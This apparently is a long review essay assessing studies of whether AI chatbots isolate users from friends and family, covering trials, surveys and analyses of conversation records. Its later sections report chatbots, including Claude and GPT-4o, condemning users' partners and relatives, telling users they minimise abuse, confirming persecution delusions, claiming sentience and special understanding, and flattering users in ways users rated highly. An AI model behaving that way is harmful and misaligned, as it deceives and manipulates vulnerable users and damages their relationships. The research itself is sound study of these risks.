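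The size of these changes is less certain than it looks. Even before the trial, 32% of the personal group chose a chatbot, compared with 20% of the impersonal group. With around 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce so large a gap. Dropout may have contributed, since the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot had more reason to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, but the people who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

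Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end. The chatbot's requests for personal information had no clear relationship with their choice. However, people who bring more problems to a chatbot will receive more sympathy from it, so the sympathy may not have caused the preference.

### Five minutes with AI or a stranger

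Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which some people talked to a human instead of an AI. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was. After five minutes of typed conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

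Most of the gap between the two groups arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, not because five minutes with AI turned people away from humans. Before the conversations, AI was already the choice of 68% of those who went on to talk to it and 62% of those who went on to talk to a stranger. Afterward, the share choosing AI rose by about 2 points in the first group and fell by about 17 points in the second. These figures are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly.

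The strangers won people over even though they wrote only about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57, and gave people who had wanted a human listener less emotional support than they expected. Participants found the strangers much less judgemental than they had feared, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Fear of judgement was one of the strongest predictors of choosing AI. A person who takes every embarrassing problem to a chatbot may therefore never discover that other people would have been kind, and could keep avoiding them even if the chatbot never criticises them.

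People who had wanted a human but got the AI also came to think it was as supportive as those who chose AI had expected. But on most measures, participants rated a conversation with AI above one with a person only if they had asked for AI. An automated analysis found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so better treatment doesn't explain the difference. Enthusiastic reviews by people who sought out a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how others would feel about one.

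We can learn little about close relationships from these experiments, because preferring AI to an anonymous stranger is quite different from preferring it to a sister, who already knows the person's situation and will still be in their life next week.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The games also involve typing words alone on a device, so this comparison isolates the chatbot's social aspect better than a comparison with a group that did nothing would.

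Among the 155 who finished, Replika had no detectable effect on loneliness or on social health, a scale covering friendships, family relationships and a sense of belonging. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. However, a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations. Most effects found in larger trials are well below that, so this result rules out a dramatic change in three weeks but not a small one.

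The one difference was that after one and two weeks, people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than people playing word games, but this difference was gone by the third week. Perhaps the conversations reminded people how much they enjoy company, or left a need unmet. The questions did not specify human company, so some people may have been thinking of Replika. But if the chatbot had been satisfying people's need for others, their wish for company should have fallen.

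Guingrich and Graziano also examined how humanlike participants found Replika, for example whether they believed it could feel love or pain. People who began the trial wanting more social contact were more likely to see it as humanlike, but lonelier people were not. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their social lives. The researchers propose that a wish for connection leads people to treat a chatbot as having a mind, which then affects how they deal with other people.

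This is a reasonable theory, but the trial did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed. The researchers also found no clear relationship between seeing it as humanlike and scores on the social health scale. And people who attributed minds to the word games also tended to say that the games had affected their social lives, so some participants may give high ratings to everything. Still, seeing the chatbot as a kind of person is probably the closest thing to a bond that this trial measured, and participants who saw it that way tended to report better relationships with friends and family.

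Few participants seem to have become attached to Replika after being assigned it for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had played their game again. Trials like this one can't show how a companion affects the few people who would become devoted to it.

### Relief from loneliness

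The best experimental evidence for companions concerns how people feel soon after using one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In another experiment, a companion kept reducing people's loneliness throughout a week of use.

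To find out why, the researchers compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could do only a few basic tasks. The reduction in loneliness seemed to depend partly on how well the chatbot kept up a conversation, but more on whether people felt heard. People asked about loneliness both before and after a chat may guess what the researchers hope to find, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they asked only afterwards, and they found the benefit again.

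Feeling less lonely for an evening could help or harm friendships. Loneliness normally prompts people to look for company, so a person whose loneliness is relieved by a chatbot may not phone anyone. But someone who feels less miserable may also find it easier to accept an invitation. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments measured loneliness but not what people did next, so they are compatible with both possibilities. The stronger wish for company among Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users counts somewhat against the possibility that chatbots make people less likely to seek company.

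In a summary for the newsletter BrainPost, Lila Metko describes a 14-day trial on the messaging platform Discord. Participants messaged a human peer, messaged a chatbot or kept a journal. Only those with a human partner became less lonely, though negative mood fell in both the human and chatbot groups. A chatbot may cheer people up without making them feel they have company.

Participants met their human partners in person at the start, which gave those partners an advantage. Some of the benefit may have come from making a new acquaintance rather than from the messages. But the advantage is realistic, since people often message friends they also see.

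### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people stop using AI assistants, whereas trials that give people a chatbot can only study what happens when they start. They recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

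Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among people who gave it up for a day. This effect is small. If loneliness roughly follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt that they had more social support. They did not spend more or less time working.

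Most of these people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore suggests that using AI can reduce people's social contact even if they have no emotional bond with it and have not changed their minds about anyone. If so, finding that chatbot users see less of their friends does not by itself show that anything like conversion has happened.

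Some participants' explanations fit displacement. They described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Asking for a recipe gives someone a reason to ring a relative, and the call may turn to more personal matters. But only 8% of the responses mentioned turning to people in this way, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and 9% said things had got worse or were mixed.

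Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest ChatGPT users benefited most from giving it up, as would be expected if it mainly took up time they would have spent with others. Loneliness did fall more among people who had held an account for longer. Perhaps these people had gradually stopped asking others for help, so losing ChatGPT changed their routines more. But early users may differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers could not randomise account age.

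Participants knew what they were giving up, and many people believe that less time with technology makes them more sociable, so some may have reported what they expected to feel. Such expectations would probably have improved their answers about mood and general wellbeing too, but neither changed detectably. Uneven dropout is more worrying. In the main trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, possibly because the longer break earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one less than $6. Adjusting for the dropout gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully recover the answers of people who left.

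Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then participants could use AI again, and the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference in use between the groups. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had made. Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered this survey, so its results are weaker evidence than those from the two-week trial.

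The trial is also a better test of ordinary users than of devoted ones. People could take part only if they were willing to be paid $40 a week to give up AI, which probably excluded many who were in love with a chatbot. Participants' contact with other people rose soon after they lost access, as we would expect if AI use had been displacing it.

### Why the results differ

These trials compare chatbots with different things, so their seemingly conflicting results on loneliness could all be true of the same person. A student who spends Friday evenings alone may go to bed feeling less lonely if he talks to a companion instead of watching YouTube, as De Freitas and colleagues found. If he talks to it for two weeks instead of messaging a classmate, he may miss out on a friendship, as the people on Discord did. If he loses access to ChatGPT, he may ask a neighbour for help with his bicycle and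 stay for a coffee.

The trials also changed people's lives by different amounts. Guingrich and Graziano assigned ten minutes of Replika a day to people who mostly did not want to continue. Zhao and colleagues took away a tool that participants had chosen and already used for work, shopping and cooking. Removing such a tool could affect dozens of small exchanges with other people, while adding a daily chat might affect none. Zhao and colleagues' trial was also about four times larger, so it could detect effects that the Replika trial would very probably have missed.

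People's preferences, their satisfaction and the time they spend with others can change separately. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, more people said they would take a problem to a chatbot, but nobody measured whether they did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives, although they spent as much time with others as before. When Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI, they saw people more often, but the rise in their satisfaction with those meetings could have been due to chance. Someone may prefer to tell a chatbot about her divorce and still have lunch with the same colleagues every day, or she may see her friends less because she no longer needs to ask them anything, even though she thinks as highly of them as ever.

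The sister's case is closer to the early stages of conversion, because she has begun to confide in someone new. But the brother's case may matter too. Most of Lofland and Stark's converts had few close ties nearby before they met the group, so hardly anyone was in a position to object. If years of using AI for practical help also leave a person with fewer friends, fewer people would be there to object if that person later formed a bond with a chatbot, even though the bond didn't cause the isolation.

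## Studies that follow or survey existing users

Experiments include few people who are likely to become devoted to a chatbot, partly because many of them already have one. Surveys of existing users can reach these people. But they chose to start using a chatbot, so researchers have to work out whether their isolation came before they started, after, or both.

### Who turns to a chatbot for company

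For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers also obtained 464,687 messages from 237 of these users, 93% of whom had had at least one conversation that looked like companionship.

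Users with fewer close ties were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and reported confiding in them more. Both links were weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and, for companionship, length of use together explained only about 3% of the differences between users. In the donated chats, network size had no detectable relationship with how many conversations involved companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to name companionship as their main reason.

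Those who did want company had lower well-being, especially if they used chatbots heavily or confided in them a lot. Relying on chatbots instead of people may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may have relied on chatbots more. If a chatbot could make up for a lack of friends, having few friends should have mattered less to the well-being of companion users than to that of other users. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this.

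*Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 1,599 Danish high-school students by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt. About 15% reported friend-like conversations with a chatbot in the past month, but most of their descriptions were about practical matters such as schoolwork. Only 39 students, or 2.4%, had used one for casual conversation or emotional support. They were lonelier and felt less supported than students who used chatbots for practical purposes or not at all.

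These students tended to start a conversation when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or wanted to confide in someone. Thinking of the chatbot as a friend did not predict how much they used it. They seem to have been looking for relief, and may not have formed the bond that the comparison with conversion requires.

A much larger Canadian survey suggests that this kind of use is no longer rare. University of Ottawa researchers analysed answers that 39,761 Ontario students gave between May 2025 and March 2026. One in five had used AI for emotional needs, and these students were more likely to feel isolated and to doubt that they mattered to others. The Danish and Canadian surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But a fifth of students is too many for this use to be confined to the few who have nobody else to talk to.

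### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured intensity of use by asking people how much time they spent with chatbots each day, how many chatbots they could discuss private matters with, and whether chatting had become part of their routine.

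People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship, and confide in them more, a year later. If two people began with similar levels of companionship use and confiding, but one used chatbots more intensively by one standard deviation, that person would be expected to score 0.32 standard deviations higher on companionship use and 0.28 higher on confiding a year later. Zhang and colleagues concluded that social engagement with a chatbot can grow out of repeated use, even if the user did not begin by looking for company.

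Part of this result reflects who was still using chatbots. By the second survey, 108 people had stopped, and the researchers scored their companionship use and confiding as zero. Lighter users were more likely to stop, so intensive use would appear to cause later companionship even if it only kept people on the app. Among the 331 who continued, the link with companionship was 0.28 when people rated their own use. When the researchers relied on people's own descriptions of the relationship, the link fell to 0.10 and could be due to chance.

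Those descriptions did become more social. In the first survey, 173 of the 331 respondents described some form of companionship, and 217 did so in the second. The share describing a romantic or intimate partner stayed between 3% and 4%.

### What the mediation model can show

Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person. The coefficients were small, at -0.17 for intensity, -0.15 for confiding and -0.14 for companionship use. If nothing else affected the relationship, a coefficient of -0.17 would mean that differences in chatbot use accounted for about 3% of the differences in time with people.

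Zhang and colleagues tested whether less contact explained users' lower well-being. They used a mediation model, which here divides the link between chatbot use and well-being into a part that runs through contact and a part that doesn't. More intensive use went with less contact (-0.17), and more contact went with higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives about -0.02, the part that runs through contact. The rest of the link was -0.06.

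Reduced contact accounts for slightly less than a third of the link in the researchers' own estimates. They wrote that it mainly explained the link because the remaining -0.06 was not statistically significant, but a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. Some of the third attributed to contact may be due to overlap between the measures, since the well-being questions asked about loneliness, support and belonging as well as happiness.

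A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use. They therefore can't tell whether anyone's contact with others had fallen. A man who saw hardly anyone in either year and chatted with the bot every evening throughout would fit the model, even though the chatbot had not reduced his time with people.

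Results from following the same people over time are weaker. Zhang and colleagues could not detect a direct link between how intensively people used chatbots and their well-being a year later, after accounting for earlier well-being and use at the time of the later survey. They also estimated use between the surveys. Heavier estimated use still went with lower well-being, but the link weakened as the estimates gave more weight to the first survey. Recent use may matter more than earlier use, but the same pattern would appear if people turned to chatbots when they became unhappy.

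About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users were less likely to return, and people with low well-being were more likely to. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the sample still lost many of the users who raise the most concern. Because dropout was uneven, the lower average well-being in the second survey is not evidence of a decline.

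In the 2025 Character.AI survey, intensive users had higher well-being than lighter users, but in the follow-up study their well-being was lower than their earlier answers would predict. One possible reason is that cheerful, sociable people are enthusiastic about many things, including chatbots, so they report high well-being in a single survey whatever the chatbot does to them. The measure of intensity also included whether people were proud to tell others about their use, which a lonely and embarrassed user would probably deny.

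### Loneliness as a cause and a result

Researchers can test whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use, if they measure both in every survey. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with adults over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, given four months apart, and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, for example to get advice about a life decision or to have company.

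Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. When their use increased, they also tended to feel more isolated by the next survey. When Folk and Dunn repeated the analysis with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not detectably reduce connection.

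In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. A few months of talking to a chatbot might make someone feel more cut off without changing how they see their social life overall. That is plausible, but Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, and such answers fluctuate for many reasons. They also called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is firmer because that pattern appeared on both measures.

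Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, such as moving house or breaking up with a partner, which might both isolate people and lead them to use a chatbot. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use. This makes such events a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out something more gradual, such as depression.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* warns of a vicious circle in which loneliness increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases loneliness. Yet average social chatbot use in Folk and Dunn's surveys did not change significantly over the year. Either the circle is weak, or some people use chatbots more and more while others lose interest. The Character.AI follow-up offers some support for the second possibility, since about a quarter of those who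 returned had stopped using chatbots.

None of this establishes that people saw less of their friends, since someone can feel emotionally isolated at a crowded dinner. Folk and Dunn may have detected a slower version of the effect in the three-week trial of sycophancy, where the agreeable chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but didn't reduce the amount of time they spent with others.

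### Before and after a first post about Replika

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared what 1,984 Reddit users posted in the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. All of these users had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep". The researchers matched them with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They based the matching on how often people posted, the words they used, and earlier signs of loneliness and depression in their writing.

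The researchers then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If everyone on Reddit became gloomier during a bad winter, that change would cancel out. The share of posts that a computer program classified as lonely rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in each of the other groups. The share suggesting suicidal thoughts also rose more, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. These increases are small in absolute terms, but such posts are rare to begin with.

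But a first post is a poor marker of first use, because someone may use Replika happily for a year and visit the forum only when something goes wrong. For example, when Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, many users were distressed, and some may have gone online to talk about it. The researchers also collected each person's entire posting history, which would include later posts in the Replika forums. People have more reason to mention loneliness there than in a discussion of Alexa's settings.

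The posts do not show a clear retreat from other people. Compared with people who wrote about ChatGPT or voice assistants, Replika users came to write slightly fewer replies for each post they started, but they showed no such difference from ordinary Reddit users. Their language also became more focused on other people relative to all three groups, although the program could not distinguish references to Replika from references to humans.

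Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, several of whom were already lonely when they started. One man chose a celebrity character who resembled his late girlfriend. Another user said a chatbot had told them to look for more people to talk to, "but then there was no one with me".

The plainest account of withdrawal came from a young woman who had a husband or partner but no longer saw the need for a circle of friends. She said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." When she tried to put human company first, she usually ended up in bed, chatting with Replika. Yet she complained that it did not understand her as fully as a real person would. She withdrew because people had become too much effort, not because she had come to think less of them, as a convert might.

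Others used chatbots to prepare for conversations with people. One man's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he practised with a character that resembled her. In an experiment, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and had half of them prepare for it with AI. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who prepared with AI were more likely to have the conversation. A chatbot can therefore increase contact when the user has a particular person in mind.

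### Isolation before use and after it

These studies support selection, in which lonely people turn to chatbots, better than displacement, in which chatbots replace time with other people. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness first and still found that lonelier people turned to chatbots more often. Displacement is plausible too, but the best evidence for it is still the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks. Zhang and colleagues' follow-up would have been much more informative if they had asked about time with other people in both surveys and had also followed people who did not use chatbots. They needed that comparison because conversation was already declining before ChatGPT existed. In recordings of more than 2,000 people, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer found that the number of words spoken per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019.

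Many of Lofland and Stark's converts were isolated beforehand too, but their isolation mattered because nobody was there to object. Lonely chatbot users seem to be looking for comfort, whether or not anyone would object. The two explanations predict different behavior in people who have few close ties but don't feel lonely. These people should take to companions readily if a lack of objections drives adoption, but have little interest if loneliness does.

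The studies so far fit loneliness better as an explanation. Among Character.AI users, having few close ties only weakly predicted using chatbots for companionship, and people with partners were slightly more likely than single people to say they mainly wanted company. A partner is in a good position to notice a new attachment and object to it, but perhaps many don't know or don't mind. Objections don't always work either. Yuan and colleagues interviewed one person who was still using chatbots even though both family and friends complained.

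## What conversation records show chatbots saying about other people

In Lofland and Stark's model, a new bond leads to conversion only if outsiders' objections lose their force. A chatbot could weaken those objections by discrediting the people in a user's life, explaining away what they say, or presenting itself as the only one who understands. Researchers can look for all three in records of real conversations.

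### Verdicts on partners, relatives and colleagues

Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model screened out those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for code, and another rated the remaining 110,233. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, with example phrases that paraphrase what people wrote.

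The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. When Claude made value judgements for users, it most often judged someone in their lives. In conversations about romance, it called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" and "manipulative", and told users to leave or block them. It described colleagues as "vultures" and parents as "abusive". Many of the users who asked about their families went on to make decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact.

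Claude had heard only one side of these stories, so it couldn't know whether a husband was abusive. Some husbands are, though, and another group of conversations involved people living with domestic violence. A reply that calls it abuse may help them get away. The ratings don't separate fair verdicts from unfair ones, so they can't show how many users Claude turned against people who had done nothing wrong.

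Claude also made confident claims about what other people were thinking. This was the most common subject of possible false beliefs, but many of the claims flattered the other person. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emojis and the timing of texts as proof that someone was in love with the user. Believing this may lead to embarrassment, but it gives the user no reason to avoid the person.

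### How common these exchanges are

Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk.

Milder problems were much more common when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The 8% includes people who had Claude write their messages to a date, so Claude must have condemned someone in a smaller share. Across all subjects, the researchers grouped 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to users' value judgements, about half a percent of the sample. Some of those judgements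 were about politicians or the users themselves.

These rates are approximate. In a test on 50 conversations, the model's severity rating matched a person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Claude is also a general-purpose assistant, so users of dedicated companion apps may have quite different conversations.

The researchers also rated how attached users seemed and how much authority users gave Claude, expecting both to increase its influence. The table lists the levels of each scale, with the researchers' examples of what a user might say.

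| Level | Attachment | Authority projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the chatbot for tasks, without emotional attachment | Treats it as a tool or an equal and disagrees freely |
| Mild | Enjoys the routine but has an independent sense of self-worth | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | "you understand me better than anyone" | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | "I don't know who I am without you" | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

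On the attachment scale, users at the moderate level already compare the chatbot favourably with other people. About 0.3% of the sample, or 4,150 conversations, reached this level or higher. Strong authority projection was rarer, and some of it was role-play in which users called Claude "Master".

In conversations that carried at least a moderate risk, users were more likely to show signs of actual harm if they were more attached to Claude or gave it more authority. These signs included acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. This fits Lofland and Stark's observation that people come to accept the opinions of those they are attached to. But a personal crisis could make someone both more attached and more easily influenced, and a single conversation can't show which came first.

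### Who raises the complaint

It matters whether a chatbot agrees with a complaint or raises it first. If Helen says her brother is controlling and the chatbot agrees, it strengthens an opinion she already held. If she mentions only that he phoned, and the chatbot calls him controlling, it gives her a new one.

Sharma and colleagues found that users almost always asked for Claude's moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answers. The published summaries contain no clear example of Claude turning against someone the user had not already presented as a problem. A summary of hundreds of conversations can easily leave out rare events, so such cases may exist, but they were evidently not typical.

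However, Claude went further than many of the complaints. A user who describes a quarrel and is told that the other person is a narcissist gets a new, and probably false, explanation for it. The diagnosis also makes a conflict that might have passed within days sound permanent. In one group of conversations about marriage, users began by describing conflicts and ended up calling their spouses "monsters" or planning how to leave.

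When some of these users added details in the spouse's favour or admitted to mixed feelings, Claude typically told them they were minimising abuse. People who live with abuse often do minimise it, so the reply may sometimes be right. But if Claude treats everything good a wife says about her husband as minimising, she can no longer talk herself out of a mistaken view of him.

These conversations seem to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more. But participants in that experiment had only one conversation, at the researchers' request. The spouses came to Claude with a grievance, and their conversations ran from about 15 exchanges to more than 100.

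Older companion chatbots also tended to follow the user's lead. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected more than 30,000 conversations that users of services such as Replika and Character.AI had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used software to score the emotions in each message. The chatbots' replies became more joyful when users were joyful and angrier when users were angry. For seven of the eight emotions measured, the user was more often the first to express the emotion strongly. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than the users, which counts against the idea that the hostility came from the chatbots.

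When users wrote something violent or sexual, though, the chatbots played along roughly 60% to 70% of the time. Chu and colleagues did not measure remarks about friends or relatives, but they give an example in which a user says it is funny to laugh at minorities and the chatbot answers, "I totally agree." A chatbot that agrees this readily would probably also agree with a user who called their sister selfish. Ordinary conversations may be tamer, because people tend to post the shocking or funny parts, and the typical excerpt had only five turns.

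Some users shut other people out against the chatbot's advice. Sharma and colleagues describe people in suicidal crises whose only contact during the conversations was Claude. Claude urged them to contact a crisis line or someone they knew, but they refused, sometimes angrily, with replies like "I don't want a human".

### Approval, and what happened afterwards

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People seem to notice a bad outcome more easily than a false belief, so their ratings are a poor way to detect harm.

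A user can give a thumbs up for many reasons, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. But in a blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, people also tended to prefer the sycophantic chatbot.

Training chatbots to win approval could make these verdicts more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They gave Claude 360 invented requests that invited a risky answer and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. Its choices were about as risky as replies picked at random, so it did not correct the problem or make it worse.

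The records contain little information about what happened to the relationships. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018%. Some users reported ending a relationship, or being blocked because of a message Claude had written for them. One typical regret was "I should have listened to my own intuition". Both rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

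The researchers also couldn't link conversations by the same person. A single transcript wouldn't show it if a woman who told Claude at midnight that she was leaving her husband made up with him at breakfast, or if another woman stopped phoning her parents over the next year without announcing it.

### Claims to be the only one who understands

In the Claude conversations, it was mainly users who said that nobody else understood them. Some told Claude "I have no one else", and one group compared it favourably with a partner, saying "you know me better than him". About half of the users in another group called their reliance on Claude a problem but continued anyway.

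In Moore and colleagues' study of 19 people who reported harm, the chatbots often claimed a special connection that other people did not have. On average, these claims appeared in 7.7% of the messages each user received, and 17 of the 19 users received at least five such messages. One chatbot wrote, "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth". Most of the conversations for which the researchers could identify the model were with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT.

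Software flagged these messages, and in a small check, human readers agreed with 7 of 11 flags. The true share may therefore be closer to 5%, but some of these users exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

Here too, the chatbot may have been agreeing with the user. Sixteen of the 19 users said at least five times that they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off. Promising to listen when nobody else will is a natural reply to someone who has just complained that nobody listens, but it is unhelpful because it means accepting that other people have failed the user and offering the chatbot as a replacement.

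Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 80% in one part of their paper and more than 70% in another. Their definition is broad and includes simply summarising what the user said. But 37.5% of messages attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas, which is much harder to explain as good listening.

Affection and claims of sentience often appeared together. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same point, though the reason can't be determined from the logs.

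The researchers had no category for messages that criticised someone the user knew, so we can't tell from their figures how often this happened. A chatbot can claim to understand a user better than anyone without criticising the user's wife, but she may still compare badly with it, as friends seemed to in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

### How users and chatbots amplify false beliefs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's conversations to examine whether the user or the chatbot was leading the other. Software marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing something impossible or wildly implausible.

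The researchers then built a statistical model of what makes the next message delusional. In this model, each delusional message raises the odds of another, and this effect fades over later turns. Users and chatbots can each influence the other's later messages as well as their own. The strength of the effect is measured in log-odds, where one extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half the effect to disappear.

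| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

When a user announces a wild idea, it has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect is almost gone a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but is the larger of the two after about two turns. The largest average effect is the chatbot's influence on itself. Once it has endorsed an idea, it tends to keep endorsing it, and the user keeps reading the endorsements.

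This partly answers the objection that a chatbot has no doctrine to teach. The chatbots seem to have picked up ideas from their users and kept repeating them, so a user who began to doubt those ideas could still hear them from the chatbot.

The model fitted the conversations much less well when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from it. This is evidence that the chatbots didn't merely echo people who would have had the same delusions anyway, but it isn't proof, because the model shows only that one side's messages help predict the other's. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour discussing a theory of time travel, each side's messages will predict the other's even if neither is persuading the other. An experiment could settle the question, but the researchers considered it unethical to induce delusions in people.

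Most of these beliefs were about conscious machines, physics or the user's special powers, not about friends and family. They could still affect how a user treats other people, because someone who believes in a great discovery has to decide what to think of a brother who doesn't believe in it.

### What happens to objections

The clearest example of neutralisation in these records is one of Moore and colleagues' 19 cases. A user discussing AI sentience with a chatbot brought in evidence against it, including articles and accounts from people the user knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that "they have worked very hard to suppress". Anyone who believes this can explain away every future objection, much as the soldier in Oklahoma could with an explanation that came from a movement.

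It is hard to say how often this happened to the others. Moore and colleagues' software flagged 2.7% of chatbot messages as explaining away evidence, but when people checked a sample, a majority of readers did not confirm a single example. Many of the flagged messages did not mention any opposing evidence.

Something similar happened in a group of Claude conversations about persecution. Users suspected they were being watched, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED" and treated ordinary events as proof. The supposed conspirators sometimes included relatives and colleagues. A man who believes his sister is helping to spy on him will take her advice to see a doctor as part of the plot. Sharma and colleagues rated these conversations as severe, so the conversations are among the 0.076%.

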